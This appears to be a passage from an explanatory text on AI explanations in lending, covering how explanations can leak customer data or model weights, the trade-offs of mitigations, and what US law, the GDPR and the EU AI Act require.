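Single words gave the judge too little context, and fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of naming a sentence. Much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning had little to do with the particular model, so the result supports models that explain themselves less than it appears to. Llama 3's reasoning raised the judge's score by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama 3's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the other two models. The reasoning therefore mostly helped the judge understand the passage, which it could do even if it left out what had decided the model's answer. The judge was also a language model, and people may use the same explanations differently.

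### What an explanation gives away

Explaining a decision to one person can reveal information about others. The approved neighbour (48, 14, 15) is a real customer, and an applicant who knows a few facts about that customer might recognise them. Prototypes and influential examples carry the same risk when they come straight from the training data. Attributions and counterfactuals don't display anyone's record, but enough of them can help an outsider infer whether a particular person was in that data.

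Explanations can also reveal the model. If the lender states the average applicant's figures along with the Shapley values, an applicant can calculate all three weights from a single letter by dividing each Shapley value by their difference from the average: −20 divided by −10 is 2, −15 divided by −5 is 3, and −5 divided by 5 is −1. That is more than one counterfactual would reveal. Withholding the averages would protect the formula but make the explanation less useful, because the applicant needs them to interpret the −20.

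Lenders can reduce these risks by constructing artificial cases, limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the scores. However, artificial cases are not evidence of how the lender treated real people, limits on queries make it harder to explore alternatives, and noise makes attributions less faithful. An ante-hoc model that anyone can read conflicts most with secrecy, because publishing the explanation means publishing the model.

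A short explanation protects the model and other customers, but may mislead someone who needs to act. If the lender tells our applicant only "income, savings", she may look for a better-paid job when a smaller dollar increase in her savings would be enough. Responsiveness scores or a counterfactual would guide her better, but only if she can change something. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compares counterfactual and causal explanations of smart-home behaviour. In a scene where no action was possible, the two explanations differed only in wording.

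### What the law asks for

Lenders don't choose freely between these kinds of explanation, because some laws entitle people to one. American and European law ask for different things.

| | US adverse-action notice | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | EU AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | refusals of credit and similar decisions, with or without AI | decisions with serious effects, made solely by automated means | decisions with serious effects that use certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person decides |
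| What the person can learn | the specific principal reasons | the logic that the system applied to their data | the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Closest family | feature attributions | counterfactuals, with a plain description of the procedure | attributions or an ante-hoc model, with an account of the human's part |

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. According to the rule's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can list "length of residence" without adding that it was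 too short.

The commentary also describes acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed. Our applicant has 80 points for income against an average of 100, 15 for savings against 30, and −15 for debt against −10. The shortfalls of 20, 15 and 5 equal the Shapley values. LIME's coefficients would be unsuitable, because they would rank savings first even for someone with plenty of savings.

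The lender may instead compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, which can change the order of the reasons. If the average applicant had an income of 42, savings of 12 and a debt of 12, the shortfalls would be 4, 21 and 3, and savings would come first. Neither comparison has to produce reasons that the applicant can act on.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU Court of Justice held on February 27, 2025, that this right meant the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result of the check.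 Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For our applicant, the lender could write that an income of 60, or savings of 18.3, would have changed the decision. A bare list of reasons, such as "income, savings", would be harder to defend because it doesn't describe how the lender used either figure. But the court didn't prescribe a method, and a single counterfactual might also not be enough if it left most of the procedure unexplained.

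Under the ruling, a company also can't refuse to explain merely by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A regulator could therefore inspect the formula and its weights even if the applicant receives only a counterfactual.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that fall outside the GDPR's rule because a person makes the final choice. It gives the affected person the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including assessing people's creditworthiness, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

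No algorithm in the earlier sections could supply all of this. Shapley values can show what contributed to our applicant's score of 80, and the loan formula can show how the lender calculated it. If a loan officer rejected her after seeing the score, the explanation would also have to cover whether the officer could overrule the model and what else the officer considered. That has to come from the lender's staff and records.

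The right to an explanation in Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so it is debatable whether the amendment postponed it too. The American rule and the GDPR right already apply.
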